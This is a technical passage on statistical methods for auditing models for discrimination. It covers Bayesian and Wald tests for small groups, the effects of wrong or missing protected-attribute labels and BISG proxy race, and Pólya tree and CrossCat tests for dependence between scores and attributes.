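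An auditor who had no particular group in mind can't use the R of 206, since one group out of 24 may look unusual by chance. A fair compromise is to spread the prior probability of dependence evenly over 24 hypotheses, one for each group, in which that group's rate differs from the rest. The average R is then about 9, and the posterior probability of dependence is 0.90. A hypothesis about what discrimination might look like can therefore matter more than the amount of data.

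### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everyone outside it instead of using a single table. Its procedure starts by counting favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group.

- If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error and rejects equality at the 5% level if the result is beyond ±1.96.
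- Otherwise, the auditor puts a uniform Dirichlet prior on the four cell probabilities, draws many samples from the posterior and calculates the gap for each. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the auditor rejects equality.

The reason for switching is that the Wald test can greatly understate uncertainty in small groups. If a group has two members and the model rejects both, the estimated variation within the group is zero. Ferrara gives the example of two girls under 18 in the "Other" race category of the Adult data. The Wald interval for their gap runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, while the Bayesian interval runs from −19 to +49 points. For a group of 1,522 people, the two intervals are almost identical.

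The exact minimum count at which an audit switches from the Bayesian test to the Wald test matters little. Across all groups and all random splits of the Adult data, the number of violations fell from 1,159 with a minimum of 1 to 1,098 with a minimum of 10, then stayed between 1,096 and 1,098 up to a minimum of 1,000. Since most groups already get the Bayesian test at a minimum of 1,000, an auditor could use it for every group and leave out the Wald test.

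Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group in which the test can detect a disparity. If the model rejects half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to count as disadvantaged. If the model rejects 30%, six rejections are enough. But if it rejects 90%, a group must have at least 35 members to count, even if all of them are rejected. This seriously limits audits of hiring, where most applicants are rejected, because a model could reject all 34 members of a group without the test detecting a disparity.

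They tried the method on the Adult data and on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and whether they reoffended. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 20 random splits and compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points. In some small groups, the gap exceeded 10 points but its interval included zero. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the test flagged none. In a large Adult group, the gap was below 10 points but statistically significant.

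These results show that the two methods disagree, but not which is right, since nobody knows the true long-run gaps. The test's consistency in small groups is partly due to low power, because a test that can hardly ever reject will give the same answer on every split. In large groups, any statistically significant gap counts as a violation, however small. Since each group is tested separately at the 5% level, an audit of 24 groups would produce about one false alarm on average even if the model treated them all equally.

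### Why the credible interval is not a probability of dependence

The Bayesian half of this procedure, like the test by Benavoli and de Campos, assigns zero prior probability to exact independence. It can therefore show whether the direction of a gap is clear, but not the probability that a gap exists.

For the model with rates of 50.5% and 49.5%, a sample of 40,000 applicants gives a 95% interval for the gap of 0.02 to 1.98 points. This interval excludes zero, so the procedure reports a violation. If a gap exists, the probability that men have the higher rate is about 0.98. But with even prior odds, the probability that any gap exists is only 0.12.

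The wide interval for the two-person group shows that the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a gap of 40 points. The auditor should report the whole interval, not only whether it contains zero.

### Sharing information between groups

Earlier fairness research also used Dirichlet smoothing for group rates. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proposed a measure called differential fairness, based on the ratio between any two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. A model satisfies it at level ε if every such ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = 0.22, applied to favourable outcomes only. If a small group has no favourable decisions, the observed ratio is zero and ε becomes infinite. To prevent this, the paper added a small number α to every count. With α = 1 and yes-or-no decisions, a group with no invitations among three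 applicants gets an estimated rate of (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%.

Smoothing removes the infinities but still treats every group in isolation. Foulds and colleagues went further with a hierarchical logistic regression, which first predicts each group's rate from separate effects for each attribute, such as being a woman or being Black. The estimate for Black women starts from that prediction and moves away from it as their own data accumulate, so the prediction largely determines the estimate for a group of five but has little effect on the estimate for a group of 5,000.

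To test this, they compared estimates of ε from 1% samples of the data with estimates from the full datasets. The table gives the average error.

| Method | Error in ε, Adult | Error in ε, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Observed proportions | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Dirichlet smoothing | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |

An error of 2.11 means the worst ratio between groups is off by a factor of about eight, and an error of 0.34 means it is off by a factor of 1.4. The reference values are medians of all the models' estimates from full-size samples, so models score better when they agree with the consensus, but the improvement on the Adult data is still too large to dismiss.

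Sharing information between groups assumes that a group's separate attributes predict how it is treated. These predictions are least reliable when a model mistreats one combination, such as Black women, but treats women and Black people in general fairly. If that group is small, the hierarchical estimate will pull its rate towards everyone else's and understate the harm. Auditors should therefore publish each small group's raw counts next to the model-based estimate, and collect more data on any group for which the two differ widely.

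## What happens when the protected-attribute labels are wrong or missing?

The calculations so far treat every applicant's recorded sex as correct. But some applicants tick the wrong box or leave the question blank, and some employers guess sex from first names. A longer log averages out chance variation in the decisions but doesn't make the labels more accurate. The harm from wrong labels depends mainly on whether the errors are related to the decisions.

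### Errors unrelated to the decision

Label error is non-differential if, among people of the same true sex, invited applicants are as likely to have a wrong label as rejected ones. Accidental errors on a form that applicants fill in before the model processes it would usually be non-differential.

Each recorded group is then a mixture of men and women. Write p₀ and p₁ for the true selection rates of men and women, v₀ for the share of recorded men who really are men, and v₁ for the share of recorded women who really are women. Recorded men have a selection rate of v₀p₀ + (1 − v₀)p₁, and recorded women have a rate of v₁p₁ + (1 − v₁)p₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

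recorded gap = (v₀ + v₁ − 1) × true gap.

The factor is 1 if every label is right and 0 if the labels are no better than coin flips. If most labels are wrong, the factor is negative and the gap changes sign.

Label errors shrink mutual information faster than they shrink the gap in outcome rates between groups, because mutual information depends roughly on the square of that gap. If the two groups are the same size and have the same label error rate e, the recorded gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap, and the recorded mutual information is about (1 − 2e)² times the true value.

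Suppose 10% of the labels in each group are wrong in the log where the model invited 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The 100 people recorded as men are then 90 men and 10 women, and we expect the model to have invited 54 of those men and 4 of those women. The table uses expected counts like these, with the uniform prior, even prior odds, and only the total count fixed.

| Labels wrong | Invited per 100 recorded men and women | Mutual information, in nats | R, 200 applicants | Posterior, 200 applicants | R, 2,000 applicants |
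|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 40 | 0.0201 | 14.1 | 0.93 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10% | 58 and 42 | 0.0129 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20% | 56 and 44 | 0.0072 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 150,000 |
| 30% | 54 and 46 | 0.0032 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 51 |

With 200 applicants, a 20% error rate in the labels removes almost all the evidence. To reach odds of 19 to 1 for dependence, the auditor would need about 680 applicants, compared with about 220 with correct labels.

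More data can make up for wrong labels in the test of dependence, but it doesn't correct the mutual-information estimate. With 2,000 applicants and 20% of labels wrong, the posterior probability of dependence is practically 1. As the number of applicants grows, this probability approaches 1 at any error rate that leaves some of the gap in the records. With 20% of labels wrong, however, the mutual-information estimate settles at 0.0072 nats, little more than a third of the true value. An auditor who converted it back into a gap would report 12 percentage points instead of 20.

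The same error rate shrinks the recorded gap more when one group is small. With 900 men and 100 women, and 10% of labels wrong in each group, 180 people are recorded as women, but half of them are men, so v₁ is only 0.5. With v₀ at 0.99, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to less than 10. Mutual information falls to about 39% of its true value, rather than the 24% expected from squaring the gap's shrinkage, because the recorded groups are closer in size than the real ones.

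### Why such errors cannot create dependence

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that non-differential error can hide dependence but never create it. Write A* for the recorded attribute. There are two ways to split up the information that A and A* together carry about the decision D:

I(D; A) + I(D; A* | A) = I(D; A*) + I(D; A | A*).

The terms with a bar are averages of the mutual information within groups of people who share the same value of the variable after the bar. Error is non-differential exactly when I(D; A* | A) is zero. The equation then becomes I(D; A*) = I(D; A) − I(D; A | A*), and since mutual information is never negative, I(D; A*) can't exceed I(D; A). So if decisions are independent of true sex, they are also independent of recorded sex.

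The inequality holds for long-run values, so an estimate from a short log with wrong labels can still be too high by chance. It also applies to the whole table, not to each pair of groups. Suppose a model invites 50 of 100 White applicants, 50 of 100 Hispanic applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, and the records list 20 of the Black applicants as Hispanic. The expected rate for recorded Hispanic applicants is then 54 out of 120, or 45%. The log shows a gap of 5 points between White and Hispanic applicants, even though the model treated them alike and the total mutual information has fallen.

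Non-differential error also leaves the false-positive rate of classical tests, such as the chi-square test, unchanged but reduces their power. *Enhancing the Power of Genetic Association Studies* (McDavid, Crane and colleagues, 2013) explains this for studies that take diagnoses from medical records. A significant result from poor labels is still less trustworthy than one from good labels, because if a test detects fewer real effects while raising just as many false alarms, a larger share of its positive results will be false.

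Burstyn, Yang and Schnatter (2014), in *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, estimated how errors in labeling who was exposed to a hazard affect false findings in medical studies with 1,500 patients and 1,500 controls. They assumed that between 70% and 100% of the tested hypotheses were false. For a moderate true effect, the median share of significant results that were false was 21% with perfect labels. It rose to 25% when the labels missed half of the exposed people and wrongly included 10% of the unexposed. The increase was larger for weaker effects.

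### Errors that depend on the decision

Suppose an employer confirms the sex of applicants it interviews. For those it rejects without an interview, it uses software that guesses sex from first names and chooses "male" when unsure. The labels of rejected women will then contain more errors than those of invited women. This differential error can make recorded sex and the interview decision dependent even when true sex and the decision are independent.

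Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with a true selection rate of 50% for both. If the log lists 5% of the invited women and 20% of the rejected women as men, the expected counts are:

| | Invited | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded men | 525 | 600 | 46.7% |
| Recorded women | 475 | 400 | 54.3% |

R is 25, so an auditor with even prior odds would put the probability of dependence at 0.96, although the decisions are independent of true sex. With 20,000 applicants and the same error rates, R would be about 10²³, so an auditor who looks only at the posterior becomes more certain of a false conclusion as the log grows. The mutual-information estimate is also wrong, at 0.0029 nats instead of zero, but it stays at about that level.

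Differential error can also hide a real gap. If 20 of the 60 rejected women in the 60-and-40 log are recorded as men, the log will have 60 invitations among 120 recorded men and 40 among 80 recorded women. Both rates are 50%, so the mutual-information estimate is zero, and the posterior probability of dependence is about 0.20.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, except for mortgages, so auditors of other loans often use proxy labels. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It uses census data to calculate the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial group r:

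P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans but 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.8.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. The more serious problem for an audit is that addresses also reflect income, which affects many decisions.

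Evidence from BISG supported a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company. Critics objected that BISG seemed to exaggerate disparities. To explain why, *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of turning probabilities into selection rates. A thresholded estimate assigns each person to a group if the probability exceeds a cut-off, and drops anyone whose probability doesn't exceed it for any group. A weighted estimate divides each person between the groups, so someone with a 0.8 probability of belonging to one group counts as 0.8 of a person in that group and 0.2 in the other.

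In one of their examples, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 residents from group a and 30 from group b, and a low-income neighbourhood has 30 and 70. The lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, so the true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b. Thresholding at 0.5 assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group a and everyone in the low-income one to group b, which gives rates of 100% and 0%. The weighted estimate gives the correct gap of 40 percentage points.

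A third estimate regresses the decisions on the race probabilities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) recommends it for lending. The next table shows all three estimates for the lender in the example and for a second lender, which approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b in every neighbourhood.

| Basis of the decisions | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted | Regression |
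|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 40 points | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Race only | 40 points | 16 | 6 | 40 |

The weighted estimate is right for the first lender because approval is unrelated to race within each neighbourhood. Regression instead requires approval to be unrelated to surname or address among people of the same race, which is true for the second lender. When that condition fails, regression can give an impossible answer, such as the 250-point gap here.

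In an audit of racial bias, the weighted estimate understates the gap if a lender treats applicants from group b worse than their neighbours from group a. The method is therefore least reliable when there is direct discrimination. Thresholding does little better for the second lender. With 200 applicants, the true labels would give an R of about 3 million, but the thresholded labels would give 3.3.

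### How proxy labels compare with reported race

Chen and colleagues tested their two estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' reported race. The public data contain no surnames, so the researchers estimated the probabilities of race from census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off for thresholding from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and generally increased the overstatement.

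In North Carolina car-insurance data, the two effects of proxy error work in opposite directions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million registered voters whose race was self-reported to the average car-insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. They guessed each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. About 74% of the voters it labelled Black were Black, but it identified only 65% of Black voters and labelled most of the other Black voters White.

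Premiums for Black voters averaged $2.66 a month more than those for White voters, according to the reported labels. Xin and colleagues first isolated the effect of mixing groups by replacing each premium with the average for the voter's reported race. The proxy labels then gave a gap of $1.71. The two-group formula from the start of this section predicts $1.76 if we ignore other groups, so the shrinkage is what non-differential error would produce. But with the real premiums, the proxy gap was $3.42, about 29% too large. Both the labeling errors and the premiums were related to where people lived. After adjustment for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the proxy still overstated the gap, giving $2.27 compared with $1.74 for reported race.

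This is a severe test of proxy labels because all the variation in premiums came from ZIP code, age and sex, and the proxy also used location. A model that relied less on location might produce less distortion.

Research on advertising is more reassuring about false alarms, but it relies on a strong assumption. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann) studies audits that run two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare the share of Black people who see each one. It proves that wrong labels make any difference in delivery look smaller and don't create a difference where none exists. The proof assumes that the platform's bias depends on people's true race. If it depends on their neighbourhoods instead, the labelling errors will be related to delivery and the guarantee no longer applies.

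In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, with a cut-off of 0.5, an estimated half of the people BISG labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those it labelled White were Black. For small biases, those error rates would reduce the measured difference in ad delivery to about 35% of its true size. In simulations with about 650 viewers per ad, the standard test missed biases that cut delivery to Black users by 8% to 26%. Larger audiences and stricter cut-offs narrowed this range, although a stricter cut-off excludes more people.

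Fisher and colleagues used 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023, in which the Black approval rate was 86.9% of the White rate. The data lack surnames, so the researchers drew artificial ones at random, using census figures on how common each name is in each racial group. The estimated ratio was typically off by 10.6 percentage points with weighting and standard census proportions, and by 2.2 points with regression and proportions adjusted for applicants' incomes.

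Only part of that 80% improvement comes from regression, because the second method also started from better assumptions about who applies for mortgages. Under the standard proportions, 45% of applicants would be Hispanic, but the real figure was 17%. The artificial surnames also favour regression, since they were constructed to be unrelated to approval among people of the same race. In a separate simulation, Fisher and colleagues let one area affect approval directly. Once this effect reached about 30 percentage points, regression did worse than the simpler methods.

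None of these studies calculated a Bayes factor or mutual information, but errors in the gaps would carry over to both statistics. If a proxy exaggerates a gap, R will grow without limit as the log gets longer.

### Missing labels

Missing labels do little harm if they are unrelated to both sex and the decision. Discarding those rows shrinks the sample but leaves the expected gap unchanged. If half the labels in the 60-and-40 log are missing at random, R falls from 14.1 to about 2.6.

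If only one group tends to withhold its label, the selection rates within groups are still right on average, but mutual information changes because the recorded group sizes change. Missing labels are more dangerous when sex and the decision jointly affect who has a label. In the earlier example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women have equal selection rates of 50%. If the log has no label for 5% of the invited women and 20% of the rejected women, the selection rate among women with labels is 54.3%, compared with 50% for men. With 2,000 applicants R is about 0.5, so the auditor would probably not be misled, but with 20,000 applicants R is about 800,000.

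The most direct protection is to publish the number of missing labels for each decision and calculate the smallest and largest gaps they allow. Suppose the 60-and-40 log also had 10 invited and 10 rejected applicants of unknown sex. If all the invited ones were women and all the rejected ones were men, the gap would be 9 percentage points; if the reverse were true, it would be 27. The true gap for these 220 people must lie in that range.

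Missing labels can also change which method an audit recommends for making a model fairer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared such methods on four prediction tasks based on US census surveys, hiding between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept every label and repeated the audit with a different random seed.

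This is a reason not to blame missing labels for ordinary instability, although repeating the audit also changed which rows it sampled. Tomar hid the labels only while adjusting the models and used the complete labels to measure the gaps, so the results do not show that missing labels are harmless when measuring dependence.

### Checking a sample of the labels

The simplest remedy is a validation sample, a set of people for whom the auditor obtains reliable labels, usually by asking them. If the error is non-differential, the auditor can estimate v₀ and v₁ from this sample and divide the recorded gap by v₀ + v₁ − 1. With 20% of labels wrong, the recorded gap of 12 points becomes 12/0.6 = 20 points.

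This correction restores the size of the gap but not the lost evidence, because the margin of error grows in the same proportion. Even if the auditor knows the error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from 3 points in women's favour to 43 points in men's favour. With correct labels, it would run from 6 to 34 points in men's favour.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction for ad audits that uses the labels' error rates to estimate how many Black and White people saw each ad, then runs the usual significance test as if the estimates were actual counts. The correction increases both the estimated difference and its random error, but the test does not account for the added error, so it would falsely flag an unbiased platform much more than 5% of the time. Their simulations could not reveal this because they used expected counts without chance variation.

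The validation sample needs to include people who received each decision, so that the auditor can estimate the label error rates separately for each group. Differential error is a difference between those rates. An employer can easily survey the people it hired, but the auditor can't use their labels to estimate the error rates among the people it rejected.

In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict race from BISG probabilities, other information and the decision itself. They use its predictions to estimate each group's share of approved applicants and of rejected applicants, then convert those shares into approval rates with Bayes' rule. The rates are correct in large samples if the average predicted probability for each group matches the group's true share, both among approved applicants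 and among rejected applicants.

The method's estimates were much closer to the true approval rates than weighted BISG's on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five states, especially for Black and Hispanic applicants. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that a small amount of labelled data could improve audits, but they trained this model on about a million labelled applications. An auditor who can label only a few hundred can't count on the same accuracy.

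Pooling reliable and unreliable labels can make a test weaker than using the reliable ones alone. McDavid and colleagues worked out when adding patients with less certain diagnoses increases a study's power and when it reduces it. Likewise, if an auditor adds 200 records with 30% of labels wrong to the 200 correctly labeled records in the 60-and-40 log, the expected R falls from 14.1 to 9.3. It is better to keep the two sets separate and model the errors in the second.

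### Putting the error rates into the Bayesian test

A Bayesian model can treat the true labels and the error rates as unknown, give them priors, and average over them. Fisher and colleagues describe a model called BIRDiE that does part of this for race. It treats each person's race as unknown and puts priors on the approval rates, but it takes the BISG probabilities as given, with no prior on their errors. Its key assumption is that surname is unrelated to approval among people of the same race, after adjusting for other factors such as location. The model can also share information between areas, which may help when location affects decisions directly.

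For a test of dependence, uncertainty about the error rates can matter more than any other part of the prior. In the log of 2,000 applicants where wrong labels produced a posterior of 0.96, for example, the auditor might suspect that some women are recorded as men but not know how many. The error rates for invited women and for rejected women could then each be anything from 0 to 25%, with all values equally probable.

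Both hypotheses can now fit the recorded proportions perfectly, because label error could produce the gap even under independence. In a large log, R then depends only on the prior density each hypothesis gives to those proportions. That density is 7.9 under dependence and 14.7 under independence, so R is 0.54 and the posterior probability of dependence falls from 0.96 to 0.35. Ten times as many applicants would barely change this result, because the log contains almost no information about its own error rates.

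Checking labels is much more useful. Suppose the auditor obtains the true sex of a sample of applicants, including 100 invited women and 100 rejected women, and finds that the log lists 5 of the invited women and 20 of the rejected women as men. The posterior probability of dependence then drops to about 0.12.

### Bounds on the disparity

An auditor who can't check any labels can still calculate the range of gaps consistent with the records. In the log of 2,000, with label error rates of up to 25% for each group of women, the gap could be anywhere from 23 points in women's favour to 6 points in men's. Mutual information could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03 nats.

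Xin and colleagues summarise work by Kallus and others showing that proxy data generally can't identify a disparity exactly, and giving methods for calculating the narrowest possible range. The range can be very wide. The lender that approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b everywhere approves 58 of the 100 people in the high-income neighbourhood and 42 in the low-income one. An auditor who knows only those totals and each neighbourhood's racial make-up can't rule out a gap of 76 points in favour of group a or 44 points in favour of group b.

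For the lender that decides by neighbourhood alone, the same method gives exactly 40 points, because everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision. Bounds are therefore most informative when the proxy information nearly determines the decision. When the range includes zero, an auditor cannot establish dependence from the records without further assumptions, no matter how high the posterior from the proxy labels is.

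## How can dependence be tested when the outputs are scores?

Many models give each applicant a score, and an employer or lender then decides where to draw the line. An auditor who tests only the final decisions can miss differences elsewhere on the scale, which will matter if the line moves. If S is the score, its mutual information with the protected attribute is

I(A; S) = Σ P(a) × ∫ p(s | a) ln[p(s | a) / p(s)] ds,

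where p(s | a) is the density of scores in group a and p(s) is the density among all applicants. The idea is the same as for a table, but the auditor can't simply plug in observed proportions, because almost every score occurs only once.

### Cutting scores into bands

The obvious solution is to cut the scores into bands and treat the result as a table. Suppose 100 men and 100 women get scores from 0 to 100:

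| | 0 to 25 | 25 to 50 | 50 to 75 | 75 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Women | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The test result depends on where the auditor divides the scores into categories. R is again calculated using the uniform prior with only the total fixed, and the posterior assumes even prior odds.

| Bands | Plug-in estimate, in nats | R | Posterior probability of dependence |
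|---|---|---|---|
| Two, cut at 50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Two, cut at 75 | 0.032 | 119 | 0.99 |
| All four | 0.086 | 680,000 | almost 1 |

A cut-off of 50 hides the difference completely, because women's scores are more spread out than men's but the same share of each group scores above 50. If the employer has already fixed a cut-off, the auditor should test the decisions it produces. Otherwise, an auditor who tries several cut-offs and reports the most striking result will exaggerate the evidence.

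Coarse bands also lose information when the difference is a simple shift. Suppose both sexes' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A cut midway between the averages gives selection rates of about 60% and 40%, and 0.020 nats of mutual information between sex and selection. The uncut scores give about 0.030 nats, so the cut loses about a third.

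Many narrow bands create the opposite problem, because they inflate the plug-in estimate. With 20 bands and 200 applicants, chance alone adds about 0.048 nats, more than the 0.032 from the cut at 75. If the bands are so narrow that each holds one applicant, the estimate is 0.693 nats whatever the scores are. R has a different weakness, because its uniform prior treats bands as unordered categories and ignores that people with scores of 61 and 62 are probably similar.

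The same problem arises if the auditor bins a numerical attribute such as age. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, simulated 100 records at a time and estimated the average distance between a model's outputs for people with a given attribute value and its outputs for everyone. In one set-up, the estimate was too high by an average of 0.012 with two bins, 0.037 with three and 0.056 with four. With more bins, there were fewer people in each, so chance differences grew and, as in the plug-in estimate, didn't cancel out.

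Their alternative gives more weight to people with similar attribute values instead of using bins, but the analyst must then choose how quickly the weights fall off. This choice matters because the best setting beat binning in all three set-ups, while the narrowest did worse than two bins in all three.

### The Pólya tree test

Filippi and Holmes (2015), in *A Bayesian nonparametric approach to testing for dependence between random variables*, test at every level of detail at once, so they don't have to choose a single set of bands. Their method applies to two numerical variables, such as age and score.

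It uses a Pólya tree, which is a prior over whole distributions. Drawing a value from one of these distributions is like dropping a ball through a series of forks. At each fork, the ball goes left with some unknown probability, which has its own prior. Each fork halves the range of possible values, so the ball's path determines the value more and more precisely. Because the probabilities are unknown, the tree can represent distributions of almost any shape.

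For two variables, each fork has four branches. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1, using a normal curve fitted to its median and spread.
2. Divide the resulting square into four equal quadrants and count the applicants in each. This gives a two-by-two table, for example of younger and older applicants with low and high scores.
3. Calculate a Bayes factor for that table.
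4. Divide each quadrant into four again and repeat, until no quadrant contains more than one applicant.
5. Multiply all the Bayes factors together.

Under independence, the left–right choice and the up–down choice at each fork are unrelated. Under dependence, the four quadrants can have any probabilities. If a quadrant's four parts contain n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ people, n in total, the local Bayes factor for dependence is

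R = [Γ(n + 4a) × Γ(n₁ + a) Γ(n₂ + a) Γ(n₃ + a) Γ(n₄ + a)] / [Γ(left + 2a) Γ(right + 2a) Γ(bottom + 2a) Γ(top + 2a)] × Γ(2a)⁴ / [Γ(4a) Γ(a)⁴].

Here "left", "right", "bottom" and "top" are the numbers of people in each half, and Γ(x) = (x − 1)! for whole numbers. Filippi and Holmes use the inverse of this ratio, so small values in their paper favour dependence. R is 1 when there is one person or none, so the calculation ends even though the tree is infinite.

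The number a equals c × k², where k is the level of the tree and c is a constant the auditor chooses. Because a increases with depth, the prior puts more weight on nearly even splits at deeper levels, so the small quadrants have less influence on the result.

The choice of c can decide the outcome. Suppose the first division of 200 applicants gives 60 younger and 40 older people with high scores, and 40 younger and 60 older with low scores. The local R is 1.0 if c = 0.1, 6.3 if c = 1, and about 12 if c is 5 or 10. Small values of c allow for extremely uneven splits, so they reduce the evidence for dependence, as a very wide prior on the gap does. Filippi and Holmes recommend c = 5 as a starting point, but strongly advise trying other values.

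The local results also show where the dependence is. In the simulations, straight-line relationships usually appeared at the first level, while curved ones appeared mainly at the second. An auditor could use the levels to distinguish a general tendency for older people to score lower from a difference confined to part of the scale.

### How it compared with mutual information

The appendix by Filippi and Holmes is one of the few direct comparisons between a posterior probability of dependence and estimated mutual information, although it uses simulated data rather than a model's decisions. They generated 500 datasets for each of five relationships: a straight line, a parabola, a sine wave, a circle and a checkerboard. The table shows how often the probability of dependence exceeded 0.5. The "shifted" version tries many positions for the first division and keeps the one with the strongest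 evidence for dependence.

| Version, sample size and noise | Line | Parabola | Sine | Circle | Checkerboard | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 150 points, noise 2 | 82% | 31% | 33% | 100% | 82% | 13% |
| Shifted, 150 points, noise 2 | 92% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Standard, 300 points, noise 4 | 45% | 17% | 21% | 91% | 56% | 9% |
| Shifted, 300 points, noise 4 | 62% | 81% | 91% | 98% | 96% | 40% |

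The standard version often misses parabolas and sine waves because they are symmetrical around its first division. The shifted version finds them, but it also gives false positives in about 40% of datasets with no dependence. Because the shifted version uses the data to choose the most favourable test, its output isn't a proper posterior probability. Filippi and Holmes suggest it for ranking many pairs of variables, where the order matters more than the exact probability. It is unsuitable for an auditor who has to accuse or clear a single model.

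For a fairer comparison with other measures, they set every method's threshold by shuffling the data, so that each raised false alarms 5% of the time. The shifted version then had about the same power as mutual information estimated from each point's 20 nearest neighbours. No method was best for every pattern. Mutual information gave its highest values for circles, while simpler measures such as squared correlation responded most to straight lines. The differences that auditors look for are more likely to resemble a line than a circle, so a flexible method may not help them much.

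Filippi and Holmes see an advantage in the Bayesian test's natural threshold of 0.5, above which dependence is more probable than not. A mutual-information estimate has no such threshold, so the auditor usually has to find one by shuffling the data. But 0.5 is a natural threshold only when the prior odds are even, and using it doesn't control the rate of false alarms, which was 13% in the smaller samples.

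When the data were independent, the probability of independence came close to 1 above about 500 points. A single two-by-two table needs thousands of applicants to reach that level, even when the rates are exactly equal. The tree needs fewer data points because each of its many quadrants adds a little evidence for independence. This can also make it miss weak dependence, as its 45% detection rate for noisy lines suggests.

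In data on 96 genes in 288 cells, Filippi and Holmes found more than 250 pairs with a probability of dependence above 0.95 but a rank correlation below 0.5, and described these as associations that correlation had missed. But with 288 cells, a correlation of 0.3 is about five standard errors from zero. A correlation test would have detected many of these pairs, which the 0.5 cut-off excluded because their correlations were weak.

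Their method can also give the probability that dependence has appeared or disappeared between two datasets, such as logs from before and after a model update. If the probabilities of dependence in the two logs are p and q, the probability of such a change is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p = 0.93 before the update and q = 0.21 after, it is 0.75. If the gap only shrank from 20 points to 10, that wouldn't count as a change, because dependence would exist in both logs.

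### Scores and categories

When the attribute is a category such as sex, the auditor can compare the groups' score distributions directly. *Two-sample Bayesian Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (Holmes, Caron and colleagues, 2009) does this with Pólya trees and gives an explicit probability that the distributions are the same.

The tree now divides only the scores. Men's and women's scores have the same probability of going left at each fork under independence, but the probabilities can differ under dependence. Each fork therefore repeats the test for a table with fixed group sizes.

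In the example of 100 men and 100 women, the first fork is at 50, and both sexes divide equally. With a uniform prior, R is 0.18 at this fork, which favours independence. In the lower half, 10 of the 50 men and 30 of the 50 women go left, and the upper half is a mirror image. With a = 4 at this level, R is about 740 for each half. Multiplying the three results gives about 95,000 in favour of dependence, so the test detects a difference that is not visible when the scores are split only at 50.

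*A Bayesian Nonparametric Conditional Two-sample Test* (Boeken, 2020) extends this approach to comparisons that account for a further variable. Benavoli and de Campos also offer tests for numerical variables and for mixtures of numerical and yes-or-no variables. Their tests all use the same kind of prior, so an auditor can compare the probabilities for a model's scores with those for its decisions.

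### CrossCat

An auditor may have dozens of columns, some numerical, some categorical and many incomplete. *Detecting Dependencies in Sparse, Multivariate Databases Using Probabilistic Programming and Non-parametric Bayes* (Saad and Mansinghka, 2017) uses a model called CrossCat that handles all of them together.

CrossCat sorts the columns into blocks, and columns in different blocks are independent. Within a block, the model sorts the rows into clusters, and each cluster has its own typical values for every column. If one cluster contains mostly women with low scores and another mostly men with high scores, sex and score are dependent.

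The right blocks are unknown, so the software draws many possible arrangements from the posterior. The mutual information between sex and score is zero when they are in different blocks and may be positive when they share one. The fraction of arrangements that put them together is therefore an upper bound on the probability that their mutual information exceeds zero. If they share a block in 30 of 100 arrangements, the probability of dependence is at most about 0.30.

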